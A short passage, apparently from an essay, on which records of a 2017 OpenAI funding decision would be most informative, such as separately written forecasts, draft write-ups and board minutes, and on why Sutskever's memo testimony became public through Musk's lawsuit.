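Forecasts would be the most valuable of these, provided that people wrote them separately before they met, because a single agreed figure in a final memorandum could come from careful discussion or from a group that had stopped arguing. If nobody wrote forecasts in 2017, drafts of the write-up might do instead, since the objections people removed can be as informative as the ones they kept.

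Coefficient Giving presumably still has its own records and could publish them, except for anything it promised OpenAI to keep confidential. The board's records would be harder to obtain. Sutskever's testimony about his memo is public because Musk sued, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to release minutes that might embarrass its chief executive or its former directors.
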